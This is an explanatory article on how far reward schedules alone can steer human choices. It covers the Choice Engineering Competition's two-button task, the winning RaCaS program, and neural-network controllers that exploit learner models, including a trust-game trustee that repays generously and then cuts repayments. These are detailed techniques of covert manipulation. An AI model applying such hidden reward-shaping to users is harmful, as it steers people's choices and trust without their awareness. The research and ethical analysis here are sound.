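# How Much Influence Over Human Choice Is Possible From Sequential Feedback Alone

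## What counts as influence through feedback alone?

Feedback-only influence means changing someone's choices through the timing, order and placing of rewards, with no message, argument or false statement. Researchers study it mostly with a simple task in which a person chooses between two buttons 100 times. Some presses earn a cent and most earn nothing. Someone else decides which presses pay, but must assign a reward to each button on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. After every press, the screen shows whether the chosen button paid, but not whether the other one would have. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set out this version in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* for the Choice Engineering Competition, an open contest to design the reward sequence that draws people most strongly toward one button.

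A person who presses only the left button for the whole session earns exactly 25 cents, as does a person who presses only the right. Tossing a coin before each press earns 25 cents on average. Given these equal payoffs, one might expect presses to split about evenly.

A reward on the button the person did not press is lost. It still counts toward that button's 25, but the person never learns of it. Suppose someone has settled on left for a while, and most of the right button's rewards fall in that stretch. When the person tries right, the first press gives no reward, and later presses rarely do because few of the button's rewards remain. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that participants under its program found roughly three rewards on the favoured button for every one on the other,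 although each carried 25. This is partly because people find more rewards where they press more, but presses on the neglected button were also rewarded less often.

The task is a bandit task, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and must discover their rewards by trying them. The learner can be a person, an animal or an algorithm. The controller sets the rewards and wants the learner to choose a particular option, called the target option. Papers usually measure influence by the target share, the percentage of trials on which the learner picks the target option, and often call it "bias". With two options, a target share of 50% means no influence.

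The controller influences the learner through a reward schedule, a list or rule that determines which choices are rewarded and when. A fixed schedule is set in advance, while an adaptive one depends on the learner's past choices. Dan and Loewenstein count about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules that satisfy the 25-and-25 rule, too many to test them all on people. Because an adaptive controller can ignore the learner's choices, the best adaptive schedule can never do worse than the best fixed one, provided the controller predicts the learner accurately.

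Even an adaptive controller must set the rewards before each press. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a trained neural network as the controller in the same task. On every trial, the network first assigned each button a reward or no reward, and the computer then "faithfully delivered" the outcome assigned to the pressed button. The network therefore had to anticipate the next press and could not withdraw a reward after the participant had chosen.

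### Persuasion, lies, prices and nudges

Philosophers tend to explain manipulation by comparing it with related kinds of influence, which *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) lists as rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Rational persuasion and coercion are easy to rule out in the two-button task, because nobody gives the person a reason to prefer left or threatens them for pressing right. The controller also doesn't change the incentives, since each reward is worth one cent throughout and both buttons carry the same number of rewards.

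Nudges are harder to separate from influence through feedback alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) credits the term to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who used it for subtle, non-coercive influences that get people to make better choices. In a standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level, which changes how the options look at the moment of choice. A reward schedule instead influences people through the results of their past choices, without changing how the options look. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their schedule a nudge, though it was not built to improve anyone's choices. Still, the two mechanisms differ enough that we can infer little about reward schedules from findings about shelf placement or default options.

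Deception is the remaining possibility, and here the case is borderline. The controller gives no false information, but the person does not know that a controller with a goal exists. Participants in the competition knew they should collect as many rewards as they could, but not that both sides had the same total rewards or that a program was placing the rewards to draw them to one side.

Experimental economists, whose journals generally refuse studies that deceive participants, have argued about whether this kind of silence counts as deception. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, cite the economist John Hey's view that there is "a world of difference" between withholding facts and stating false ones, and that only the false statement deceives. Their own survey of 788 researchers found opinion much more divided than Hey's view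 suggests. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a USC Schaeffer Center summary by one of the three, reports that economists rated the strategic omission of relevant information among the most deceptive practices on the list. The information withheld in the button task is relevant, because a participant who knew that both buttons carried 25 rewards would have good reason to go back to the one that had produced few rewards so far.

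In an influential philosophical account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. By this definition, the reward schedule counts as manipulation even if it involves no lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but visible, so hiddenness cannot be the whole definition. Because this objection shows only that some manipulation is visible, it does not rule out the reward schedule as manipulation.

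What is hidden also matters. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers of the competition's winning program recalls that colleagues who tried early schedules kept announcing that they had figured out the logic. They had noticed a pattern in the rewards, but a participant could not tell its purpose from the pattern. Some philosophers think a covert purpose is enough for manipulation, even when the influence is visible.

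In everyday life, the closest comparison is probably selective truth-telling. Rewards are the person's only evidence about the buttons, and the controller influences which evidence they see. Although each piece of evidence is genuine, the evidence as a whole is misleading. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the result as "a false estimate of reality established by incomplete evidence".

*An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes a computer science version of the problem in which the controller has more power. An adversary intercepts each reward before it reaches a bandit algorithm and may alter it. A controller who must deliver the rewards that the schedule assigned cannot do this.

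The definition of feedback-only influence specifies a method but not whom it serves, so it doesn't settle whether the influence is wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) splits manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The button task includes intent and covertness by design, but harm has to be measured and may be absent. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the same methods can serve cooperative ends, and in another of their experiments they trained a controller to bring about a fair division of money.

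### Why both options must carry the same number of rewards

Without the 25-and-25 rule, the problem would be trivial. The controller could put every reward on the target option and none on the other, and people would learn to choose the target. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect already covers this case: responses "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more likely to recur in the same situation. Dezfouli and colleagues give their controllers a reward budget "to avoid triviality". The equal-reward constraint is the strict form of that budget, in which each option gets the same number of rewards.

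How far would plain overpayment go? Behaviour analysts describe choice between two paying options with the generalized matching equation:

log(B₁/B₂) = a · log(R₁/R₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the rates at which the learner chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates of reward those choices produce. The exponent a measures sensitivity to the difference in reward, and b measures any standing preference for one side. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical a of about 0.8 from experiments with non-human animals. With that value, no standing preference, and three times as much reward from the left option as from the right, the learner chooses left 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4 times for every choice of right, a target share of about 71%. A controller with a larger reward budget for one side could reach that share without any skill in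 placing rewards.

The equation gives 50% when reward rates are equal. But R₁ and R₂ count the rewards the learner receives, while the equal-reward constraint applies only to the rewards the controller assigns. Much of the controller's scope for influence comes from the difference between assigned and received rewards. The rest comes from the order in which rewards arrive. The law of effect implies that the controller should reward the target option, but it doesn't specify where in the sequence to place the 25 rewards for each option.

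### How a learner turns rewards into choices

For that the controller needs a model with numbers in it. The standard one is Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a running estimate Q of what each option pays. After each choice the estimate for the chosen option changes by this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice was rewarded and 0 if it was not. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest outcome. The estimate for the other option does not change.

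A second rule, called softmax, turns the estimates into a probability of choosing:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right)))

If β is zero the learner tosses a coin. If β is large the learner nearly always takes the option with the higher estimate.

A four-trial example shows how the two rules work. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 3, and both estimates start at zero. Each button gets one reward in four trials, the same rate as in the full task. The controller's target is the left button, and it places left's reward on trial 1 and right's reward on trial 2. Suppose the learner presses left, left, right, left.

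| Trial | Chance of pressing left | Press | Outcome | Q left afterwards | Q right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | left | paid | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | left | nothing (right's reward goes unseen) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 68% | right | nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 68% | left | nothing | 0.125 | 0 |

On trial 1 the estimate for left rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, so the chance of left on trial 2 is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%. Pressing left again on trial 2 earns nothing, so the estimate halves to 0.25 and the chance of left on trial 3 drops to 68%. The learner tries right on trial 3, one trial too late to earn a reward, and so gains no reason to choose it again.

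If the controller moves right's reward from trial 2 to trial 3 and the presses stay the same, the press on right is rewarded. The estimate for right then rises to 0.5, and the chance of left on trial 4 falls from 68% to 32%. Each button still carries one reward in four trials.

The controller could not have known that the learner would try right on trial 3. But the learner is most likely to choose left just after left has been rewarded, so trial 2 is the safest trial for hiding right's reward. The plan could also have failed, because the learner had an even chance of choosing right first and missing left's reward. With 25 rewards per side, the controller has room to recover from such bad luck, and an adaptive schedule, unlike a fixed one, can respond to it.

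Real people are more complicated than this learner, so researchers who fit such models to human choices usually add parts. *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans* uses the same update with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes, and *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* adds a minimum rate of random choice that learning never removes. LaFollette et al., in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, argue that the update itself is nonlinear. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* presents evidence that repeating a choice makes people favour it, apart from any reward. If so, early presses on the target option would help the controller both through any reward they earn and through the repetition itself. The sums above show why placement matters, but they can't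 be used to predict what any particular person will do.

### What "how much" can mean

The most common measure of influence is the size of the shift in choices. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that under the competition's winning program, an average of 69.8% of presses were on the target, about 20 presses in 100 more than an even split. That average includes people whose choices the schedule shifted almost entirely to the target and people whose choices it barely changed.

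How much the shift reduces a person's earnings depends on the comparison. Participants under that program earned about 25 rewards, which is what tossing a coin would have earned them. Theorists often measure loss by regret, which is how much less a learner earned than the best single option would have paid over the same sequence, and this is also close to zero. The loss is larger compared with the rewards available to find. Participants whose target share stayed between 40% and 60% averaged 28 rewards, while the rest averaged 24.6. It is hard to say how much of this 3.4-cent gap the schedule caused, because people who like to explore will both stay near 50% and find rewards that others miss.

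The button task gives little evidence about how long the shift lasts. The target share rose through most of the session and stayed well above 50% until the session ended at trial 100, but the organisers planned only one session per person. The Q-learner in the miniature would lose half its estimate for left with every unrewarded press, so its preference would fade within a few presses once the rewards stopped. Testing whether a person's preference fades as quickly would require recording their choices after the controller stops assigning rewards.

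## How far can a reward schedule shift choices when both options pay equally?

Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition in 2019 to find a strong reward schedule and to compare two ways of designing one. People who design choices for others usually work from qualitative principles, such as that first impressions stick, an approach known as choice architecture. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether a numerical model of learning would do better, and called that approach choice engineering. They gave the example of a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week. The organiser knows which lecturers are interesting, has a limited number of them, and must decide when in the year to schedule them so that students keep coming.

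The competition had one track for fixed schedules and another for adaptive ones, to be judged separately. Entrants had to say whether they had started from a quantitative model or from qualitative principles. To help the modellers, the organisers published the choices of 400 people they had already tested on various fixed schedules.

### What the simulations promised

Dan and Loewenstein first tried several schedules on a simulated Q-learner. The schedule representing a choice architect's approach put all the target's rewards at the beginning of the session and all the other button's rewards at the end, on the theory that early experience matters most. The Q-learner chose the target on 55% of trials. The learning rule suggests why the gain was so small. The learner comes to prefer the target during the early rewards, loses that preference in the long middle stretch when neither button is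 rewarded, and may come to prefer the other button once every press of it is rewarded.

A fixed schedule optimised for this learner raised the target share to 64%, and a neural network that placed the rewards adaptively raised it to 70%.

Both of those controllers had a correct model of their learner. Dan and Loewenstein also optimised schedules for CATIE, a model in which people respond to recent sequences of outcomes as well as to averages, and ran them on the same Q-learner. The fixed schedule reached 53% and the adaptive schedule 52%, so both did worse than the crude rule of putting the target's rewards first. The adaptive schedule could use every choice the learner made, but this didn't help because its model of the learner was wrong. The 70% figure came from a learner whose rules the designers had written themselves. It was not yet known whether anyone's model of people, or intuition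 about them, was good enough to come near that figure.

### How the winning program worked

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person received 40 cents for taking part, plus any rewards, and was assigned only one schedule. The organisers used a procedure called successive rejects, giving more participants to the schedules that were doing well so far, to rank the leaders precisely without spending much on the weak ones.

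RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", achieved the highest target share in either track. Two doctoral students in computational neuroscience, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, wrote it for the adaptive track and entered two nearly identical versions. *Behind RaCaS* describes how they started with fixed schedules. They clustered the target's rewards early. They held back many of the other button's rewards until the end and hid others immediately after a target reward, because people seldom switch right after a rewarded press. Some colleagues thought they had figured out these schedules, which gave the two designers the idea that a pattern might attract people for its own sake.

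RaCaS is based on the assumptions that people like finding a pattern and keeping it going, dislike losing it, and test a hunch by looking for confirmation. The program therefore rewards presses on the target at regular intervals, which change over the session.

| Trials | Presses on the target that pay |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second |
| 12–25 | every third |
| 26–40 | every fourth |
| 41–60 | every fifth |
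| 61–80 | every fourth |
| 81–100 | every third |

Suppose the target is the left button and a person presses it from the start. At first, every second press earns a reward. Soon after trial 11, a reward comes only after two unrewarded presses, then three, then four. Because the gaps grow, anyone who has worked out one rule soon has another to find. The growing gaps also make the rewards last longer. At one reward for every two presses, the target's 25 rewards would be gone by trial 50, but on this schedule someone who always presses left still has a few to come after trial 80.

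If the person tries the right button, the pattern stops, and it restarts only when they have gone back to the left and stayed there. Under a fixed schedule, someone who knew that the left button rewarded every fourth press would have good reason to press the right button for the three unrewarded turns and return to the left for the fourth. RaCaS removes this advantage by making the left button's reward depend on staying. To keep people from giving up, the program switches to an easier version of the pattern after ten unrewarded presses in a row.

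The rules also require RaCaS to assign all 25 of the right button's rewards. It places them on trials where the left button is also due to pay, when a person following the pattern has most reason to press left. Any right-hand rewards it can't hide this way go into the last trials. The method depends on people following the pattern on trials where both buttons pay, since anyone who presses right on one of them gets a reward.

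### What it did to people's choices

The two versions of RaCaS produced average target shares of 70.4% and 69.2%, a difference well within chance. The average across all 262 people who faced either version was 69.8%. Because the second version reproduced the first's result, it is somewhat less likely that RaCaS came top in the contest merely by luck.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.16, meaning the average shift away from 50% was 1.16 times the standard deviation between people. The standard deviation was therefore about 17 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, roughly one person in eight would have chosen the target option less than half the time.

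Some of that spread would exist under any schedule. *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias* (Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people often favour one response even when the feedback treats both alike. If a controller is set to increase left choices, a person who prefers the right button starts with a bias against that target. Such preferences widen the range of results, but they shift the average only if more people lean one way than the other.

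RaCaS also beat every fixed schedule. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the best one was 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other, which puts the best fixed schedule at about 65%. That schedule therefore achieved about three-quarters of the shift that RaCaS did, without adapting to each person's choices. The tests imply samples of about 600 people for the fixed schedule and 131 for each version of RaCaS, enough to make the ranking fairly secure.

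Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think 69.8% is a lower bound on what their approach could achieve. They chose several of the program's settings arbitrarily and adjusted it only through internal pretests. The program also sometimes left many of the target's rewards for the last trials, when there was little time left for them to influence choices. A first attempt tuned this way is unlikely to have found the best settings, but the competition doesn't show how much higher a better version would score.

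### What it cost them

People under RaCaS earned about as much as someone choosing by coin toss would. Their average had a 95% confidence interval of 24.9 to 25.8 rewards. People tended to earn less the further their choices were from an even split between the two buttons (a correlation of −0.35).

Comparing RaCaS with the other entries gives a better estimate of how much the schedule itself reduced earnings, because the organisers assigned participants to schedules at random. Under the competing schedules, participants near an even split averaged 30.6 rewards and the rest averaged 28.6. Participants assigned to RaCaS therefore earned between three and five fewer rewards, at one cent each, than they would have under a competing schedule. The loss is small in money but is more than a tenth of what people earned under the competing schedules.

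Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people gave up money to hold on to a "specious regularity". This fits the closing trials, when the program often had many right-hand rewards left to place and people who stuck with the left button missed them. It fits less well earlier in the session, when there was little for people to find by exploring. When both buttons pay on the same trial, a person can collect only one of the two rewards. If RaCaS paired all its rewards this way, only 25 trials would pay anything, and nobody could earn more than 25 cents. Under the simple schedule that puts the target's rewards first and the others last, a person who switched sides at the right time could collect nearly all 50 rewards. People probably earned less under RaCaS in large part because pairing reduced the total they could collect, and only partly because they were reluctant to explore.

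The stakes were also low. A participant who suspected that the other button had rewards they hadn't found could gain only a few cents by checking, and the competition can't show whether people would explore more for larger sums.

### Which idea won?

The competition's organisers and the designers of RaCaS drew nearly opposite lessons from it. The organisers' results article, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. *Beyond intuition* (2025), the European Friends of the Hebrew University's announcement of that article, credits the most effective schedule to the CATIE model and says it significantly outperformed schedules built on Q-learning and on intuition. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, who designed RaCaS, regard their victory as evidence that a qualitative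 idea about people can beat the models.

The CATIE schedule and RaCaS cannot both have been the most effective in the whole competition. The most likely explanation is that the organisers were writing only about the fixed track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say the organisers' 2023 preprint covers that track. The announcement also mentions more than 3,000 participants, which is consistent with the 3,259 people who were given a schedule other than RaCaS. If so, the CATIE schedule was the best fixed one, at about 65%, and RaCaS was the best overall.

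Both published accounts come from people whose own entries did well, so neither is disinterested. Plonsky, an author of the results article, designed CATIE with Ido Erev, a colleague at the Technion in Israel. His coauthorship was within the rules, since the 2019 call had said that winners might be invited to join as coauthors.

CATIE stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. The contingent average differs most from Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps one number for each button and does not store the order in which the rewards came. A learner using contingent averages looks back to earlier moments that followed the same recent run of outcomes, and favours the button that brought the best rewards after them. The other parts are tendencies to follow recent trends in the rewards, to repeat the last choice, and to sometimes try alternatives.

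*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), the paper behind the model, shows why order might matter to someone designing a schedule. In a large set of earlier experiments, people who had just received a rare good outcome from a risky option were quite likely to choose it again on the next trial. The probability fell to its lowest point on the trial after that, then climbed for about 15 trials before falling again. A Q-learner doesn't show this pattern because its estimate moves toward each new outcome. If people behave the same way with two buttons, the trial immediately after a target reward is a good time to place a reward on the other button, because people are likely to choose the target again and not see it. One trial later is a bad time, because they are more likely to switch and find it.

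A schedule made for CATIE did best on people, ahead of the Q-learning schedules, but in the 2019 simulations such a schedule barely moved a Q-learner. This suggests that people resemble CATIE more than they resemble a Q-learner, at least in this task. Dan and Loewenstein had wanted the competition to compare models this way, by how well a designer can use each one to shape behaviour instead of by how well it fits old data. However, an entry's score also depends on how well its designers searched for a schedule and on the numbers they put into the model, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the model is poor.

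The evidence that model-based schedules outperform intuitive ones is weaker. The announcement's claim may be true of the intuitive schedules as a group, but *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's best intuitive fixed schedule reached roughly 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner of the fixed track. The winning model-based schedule did about one percentage point better.

The case for intuition over models also has a gap, because RaCaS could respond to each person and the CATIE schedule could not. In the 2019 simulations, switching from a fixed to an adaptive schedule based on the same model raised the target share by six points. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about five points, so being adaptive could explain its whole lead, without any effect of regularity. A fairer test would compare RaCaS, on people, with an adaptive schedule optimised for CATIE, of the kind Dan and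 Loewenstein had already built for their simulations. RaCaS could also be compared with the neural-network controller that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on human choices.

The two ideas are also more similar than the dispute makes them seem. The 2017 paper explains its results partly by people's efforts to discover patterns, so CATIE has pattern-seeking built into it. RaCaS's designers identified the same tendency by listening to their colleagues, but they also claim that people value a pattern for itself, beyond the rewards it helps them find.

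### Did regularity do the work?

The competition can't settle that claim, because RaCaS combined a regular pattern with several other features that would attract an ordinary reward learner. During the first 11 trials, the target gives a reward on every second press and the other button gives none, which is enough to start a preference in anyone who responds to rewards. After that, staying with the target brings rewards and leaving it usually doesn't. The preference then strengthens itself, because the program can hide more rewards on a button that people rarely press. The final split is also about what the matching equation would predict from the rewards people received, although this is weak evidence because choices and received rewards influence each other.

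Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the possible causes. Regularity might have attracted people because it made events predictable, because it gave them a feeling of control, or because a correct prediction is rewarding in itself. A dislike of risk or ambiguity could also explain the result, they add, since the target was the button whose behaviour people felt they understood. Participants pressed the target faster than the other button, which the researchers connect with a reduced tendency to explore. But people also tend to be faster when they repeat an action they have just done, whatever their reason for doing it.

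It seems less likely that the controller only has to create a good first impression, after which people neglect the other button and never correct their mistake. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The road not taken*, with 300 people and two bags containing the same mix of coloured balls. The computer first drew 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, to make one bag seem better, and participants then chose for themselves. The researchers found no lasting preference when the outcomes were gains or nothing, as in the button task, but they did find signs of one in a second experiment, where the outcomes were losses or nothing. Harris and colleagues had earlier found that people sampled fairly evenly and corrected their first impression when only a quarter of the draws paid, the same rate as in the competition.

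No controller hid rewards in those experiments, so participants could correct themselves by exploring after the opening phase. RaCaS counteracted that correction throughout the session. This suggests that its continuing control over where the rewards fell mattered more than the early lead it gave the target, but it is still unclear whether the rewards had to form a pattern.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues propose experiments that would help show whether the regular pattern of rewards contributes to the result. Researchers could ask participants how much control they felt and how sure they were of when the next reward would come, then ask them to reproduce the pattern. They could also compare programs that differ in how regular the target's rewards are. The most informative version would replace RaCaS's steady intervals with irregular ones of the same average length and keep everything else,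 including the paired rewards and the penalty for straying. If the target share stayed near 70%, the hiding of rewards would be enough to explain the result. If it fell substantially, the pattern itself must have contributed.

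## Can a machine learn to steer people by rewards?

Dezfouli and colleagues used records of human choices to train a controller toward a goal, without any theory of how people learn. The controller led new participants to choose the target on 70% of trials. RaCaS reached 69.8% in the same task with no fitted learner model, using a hand-written rule based on two people's hunches about what attracts other people, so machine training did not produce a stronger effect than intuition. The advantage of machine training is that it needs no hunch, and the same procedure produces a controller for a different game when given data from that game.

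### Training a controller without people

A program could learn to steer people by trial and error on real participants, but it would need far too many of them. Dezfouli and colleagues chose their controller for the two-button task by running each of 162 candidates through 2,000 simulated sessions. At about 65 cents per session, running all 324,000 with real participants would have cost more than $200,000, not counting training. So the researchers used people only to supply the initial data and to test the finished controller.

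They first built a learner model. It was a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a set of numbers as its internal state and updates them after every trial. The network takes in the last press and whether it paid, and gives a probability for each button on the next press. Training adjusts the network to make this sum, taken over all people and trials, as small as possible:

L = −Σ log P(the button the person pressed)

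If the network gave an 80% probability to the button that the person then pressed, the trial adds 0.22 to the sum. If it gave that button only 20%, the trial adds 1.61. Unlike Q-learning, the network has no built-in rule for how a reward changes a preference, so it has to learn one from the data. The data covered 484 people and came from Dan and Loewenstein's published experiments. Dezfouli and colleagues tried networks with between 3 and 10 internal units, very few by the standards of the field, and the 10-unit version predicted these people best.

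The controller is a second neural network, which learns by playing against the first. On each trial it has four possible moves: reward both buttons, only the left, only the right, or neither. It scores a point whenever the learner model presses the target. The training method, deep Q-learning, is a larger relative of the Q-learning rule. For each move u in each situation s, the controller estimates how many target presses will follow. In simplified form, training pushes the estimate toward

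Q(s, u) = r + max Q(s′, u′)

Here r is 1 if the learner model pressed the target on this trial and 0 otherwise, s′ is the situation on the next trial, and the maximum is over the controller's next moves u′. Because of the second term, a move such as keeping a reward in reserve can score well for an effect that comes many trials later. The situation includes the learner model's internal state, its current probability of pressing each button, the trial number and the number of rewards already assigned. The task software enforces the equal-reward constraint. It blocks a 26th reward on either button, and if a button still needs ten rewards with ten trials left, the software assigns it one on every remaining trial.

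When a real person plays, the learner model no longer makes choices. It receives the person's presses and rewards and updates its internal state, which the controller uses to set the rewards for the next trial. Training ended before the test participants arrived, so the controller adapted its rewards to each person's choices but did not learn new tactics from them. A news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, could give the mistaken impression that the machine discovered people's weaknesses while they played.

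### The two-button result

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on a learner whose rules they knew. They generated choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, trained a network to imitate them, and trained a controller against the network. The controller reached a target share of 73.8% on the imitation and 73.4% on the Q-learner itself. Dan and Loewenstein's controller, built with full knowledge of the Q-learner's rules, had reached 70%. So for a simple learner with plenty of data, training the controller on an imitation barely reduces its influence.

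People were harder to imitate. The controller trained on the human data reached 76.4% on its learner model and 70% on 157 new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, all of whom were included in the analysis. A shift that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap of about six points may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people who took the test. Another likely cause is that training the controller strengthens any tactic that works on the network, including tactics that depend on the network's mistakes and therefore fail on people. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

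### What the controller does with its rewards

Nobody programmed the controller's tactics, so Dezfouli and colleagues had to infer them from simulated sessions against the learner model. The descriptions below come from a few example runs, not from a count of what happened with people.

In one run, the controller starts by rewarding the target button continuously. Once the learner model has settled on the target, the controller places the other button's rewards where the learner model will not encounter them. It also begins rewarding the target only some of the time, which psychologists call partial reinforcement. This barely changes the learner model's preference and saves rewards for later. If the learner model tries the other button, the controller briefly rewards the target more often until the learner model returns to it.

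In another run, the controller uses a tactic that a human designer might easily miss. The learner model in this run tends to alternate, so after an unrewarded press of the non-target button, it usually returns to the target on the next trial. The controller therefore places a non-target reward on the trial immediately after each non-target press. In the earlier worked example, the safest trial for hiding such a reward came just after the target had given a reward. For a learner that alternates, the trial after an unrewarded non-target press is also safe.

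The controller trained on Q-learners, by contrast, gives the target only a few rewards through the first half of the session and the other button none, yet this keeps the chance of a target press at around 70 to 80%. So few are enough because, under the Q-learning rule, if both estimates start at zero, the other button's estimate stays there, while unrewarded presses on the target shrink its estimate toward zero but never below it. Toward the end, the controller uses up the other button's rewards whenever the learner favours the target, and rewards the target more often to offset any of the other button's rewards that the learner finds.

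That plan leaves all 25 non-target rewards for the second half, so about every other trial there must have one. Anyone who tries the non-target button then has a good chance of getting a reward. A Q-learner seldom tries it once it has learned to choose the target, but many people explore or alternate regardless of past rewards, so the plan probably works poorly on them.

### Rearranging when people must hold back

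The second experiment used the same framework without rewards. Participants did a go/no-go task, pressing the space bar when they saw one shape and holding back when they saw another. Of the 350 trials, 90% called for a press. The controller could influence when the rare "do not press" trials came, but not how many there were. It set the probability of a rare trial from the trial number and the count of each kind so far, then drew the next trial at random with that probability. It had no information about how the participant was doing.

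Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 770 people who had seen the rare trials in random order, then ran the controller on 139 others. Errors rose from an average of 9.5 to 11.7. The controller spread the rare trials over the whole session but put more of them toward the end, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake. Putting them all at the end would probably have backfired, because people would have had to stay alert only briefly.

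Two extra mistakes in 350 trials is a small effect, and the researchers measured it only in people who made fewer than 32 errors, a cut-off that removed about the worst quarter of the original sample. If the controller pushed some people past the cut-off, the analysis dropped the people it had affected most, and the true effect is larger. But the researchers collected the random-order data before the controller's data, so some of the difference could come from the two groups of people. The experiment tested the timing of stimuli and provides little evidence about how far rewards can steer choices.

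### Repaying trust

The third experiment again uses rewards, this time as repayments from a partner. A person plays ten rounds as an investor, and the controller plays the trustee. In each round the investor receives 20 units and may send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

This experiment had no equal-reward constraint. The controller decided how much the investor got back as well as when, so the results can't show the effect of timing alone. They do show that a controller can balance present gains against future ones. It gives up every unit it returns, but people who get more back tend to invest more in the next round.

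Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 232 people whose trustee had made random repayments. They then trained two controllers: one scored points for its own earnings, and the other, the fair controller, lost points at the end for any gap between its total and the investor's. In tests on 209 people, the first controller earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair controller. The fair controller, tested on 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap than either the random trustee or the first controller. Both controllers did slightly worse with people than with the learner model, as in the two-button task.

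The earnings-maximising controller repays generously at first, then cuts repayments sharply, and returns nothing in the last round. Suppose an investor cautiously sends 4 units, which are tripled to 12. In the early rounds the controller may return 75% of them, so the investor gets back 9 and the controller keeps 3. If the investor later sends 16 units, the controller receives 48. If it then returns 25%, it keeps 36 and the investor gets back only 12.

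The fair controller also starts with high repayments when investments are small, because it can't equalise earnings without enough money to divide. If the investor sends x units, both sides end the round level when the trustee returns this share of the tripled amount:

share = 2/3 − 10/(3x)

For an investment of 10 units, the share is one third, close to the roughly 30% that the controller returned. Each side ends with about 20 units. Below 5 units, the formula gives a negative share because the investor finishes ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. The only way to even the totals is then to encourage larger investments in later rounds.

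The earnings-maximising strategy comes closer to deception than anything in the two-button task, because a partner's repayment, unlike a button's reward, is also evidence of intentions. An investor who gets 9 units back for 4 may reasonably conclude that the trustee is reliable, and the controller profits because that conclusion is false. The fair controller also makes generous early repayments to encourage investment, but the trust they create is largely justified.

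One could defend this as ordinary play in a game whose rules everyone knows, much as bluffing is acceptable in poker. The trustee makes no promise, and Dezfouli and colleagues point out that investors may grow cautious as the last round approaches, since a selfish trustee has no reason to repay then. This defense is weaker for the middle rounds, when a partner who repaid well at the start still seems to have reasons to keep doing so.

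### Why the learner model is the bottleneck

In all three experiments the controller practised only on a learner model, so it could suit people no better than that model did. Dezfouli and colleagues measured how much this matters by swapping controllers in the two-button task. They ran the controller trained for people against the network that imitated Q-learners, and the controller trained for Q-learners against the network that imitated people.

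| Controller trained for | Target share on the network imitating Q-learners | Target share on the network imitating people | Target share on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% | not tested |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Measured from 50%, each mismatched controller shifted choices less than a third as far as the matched one. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same kind of failure in simulation when they ran schedules designed for the CATIE model on a Q-learner. The 58.1% also comes from simulation, with the Q-learning controller run against an imitation of people, and nobody has run that controller on real people.

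Even when the model predicts people well, the controller can take them into situations that the training data don't cover. Suppose that nobody in the data ever pressed one button 15 times in a row without a reward. The network still gives a probability for the next press, but it is a guess. If the guess is that people keep pressing, the controller will learn that it can let 15 presses go unrewarded and save the rewards for later. Real people may leave after eight. The harder the training pushes for a high target share, the more likely the controller is to find and rely on such errors. Machine learning researchers call this extrapolation error.

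Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit the problem. As a remedy, they also propose running the controller on people, adding the resulting choices to the data, retraining the learner model and the controller, and repeating. They expect this to converge in many cases but did not try it.

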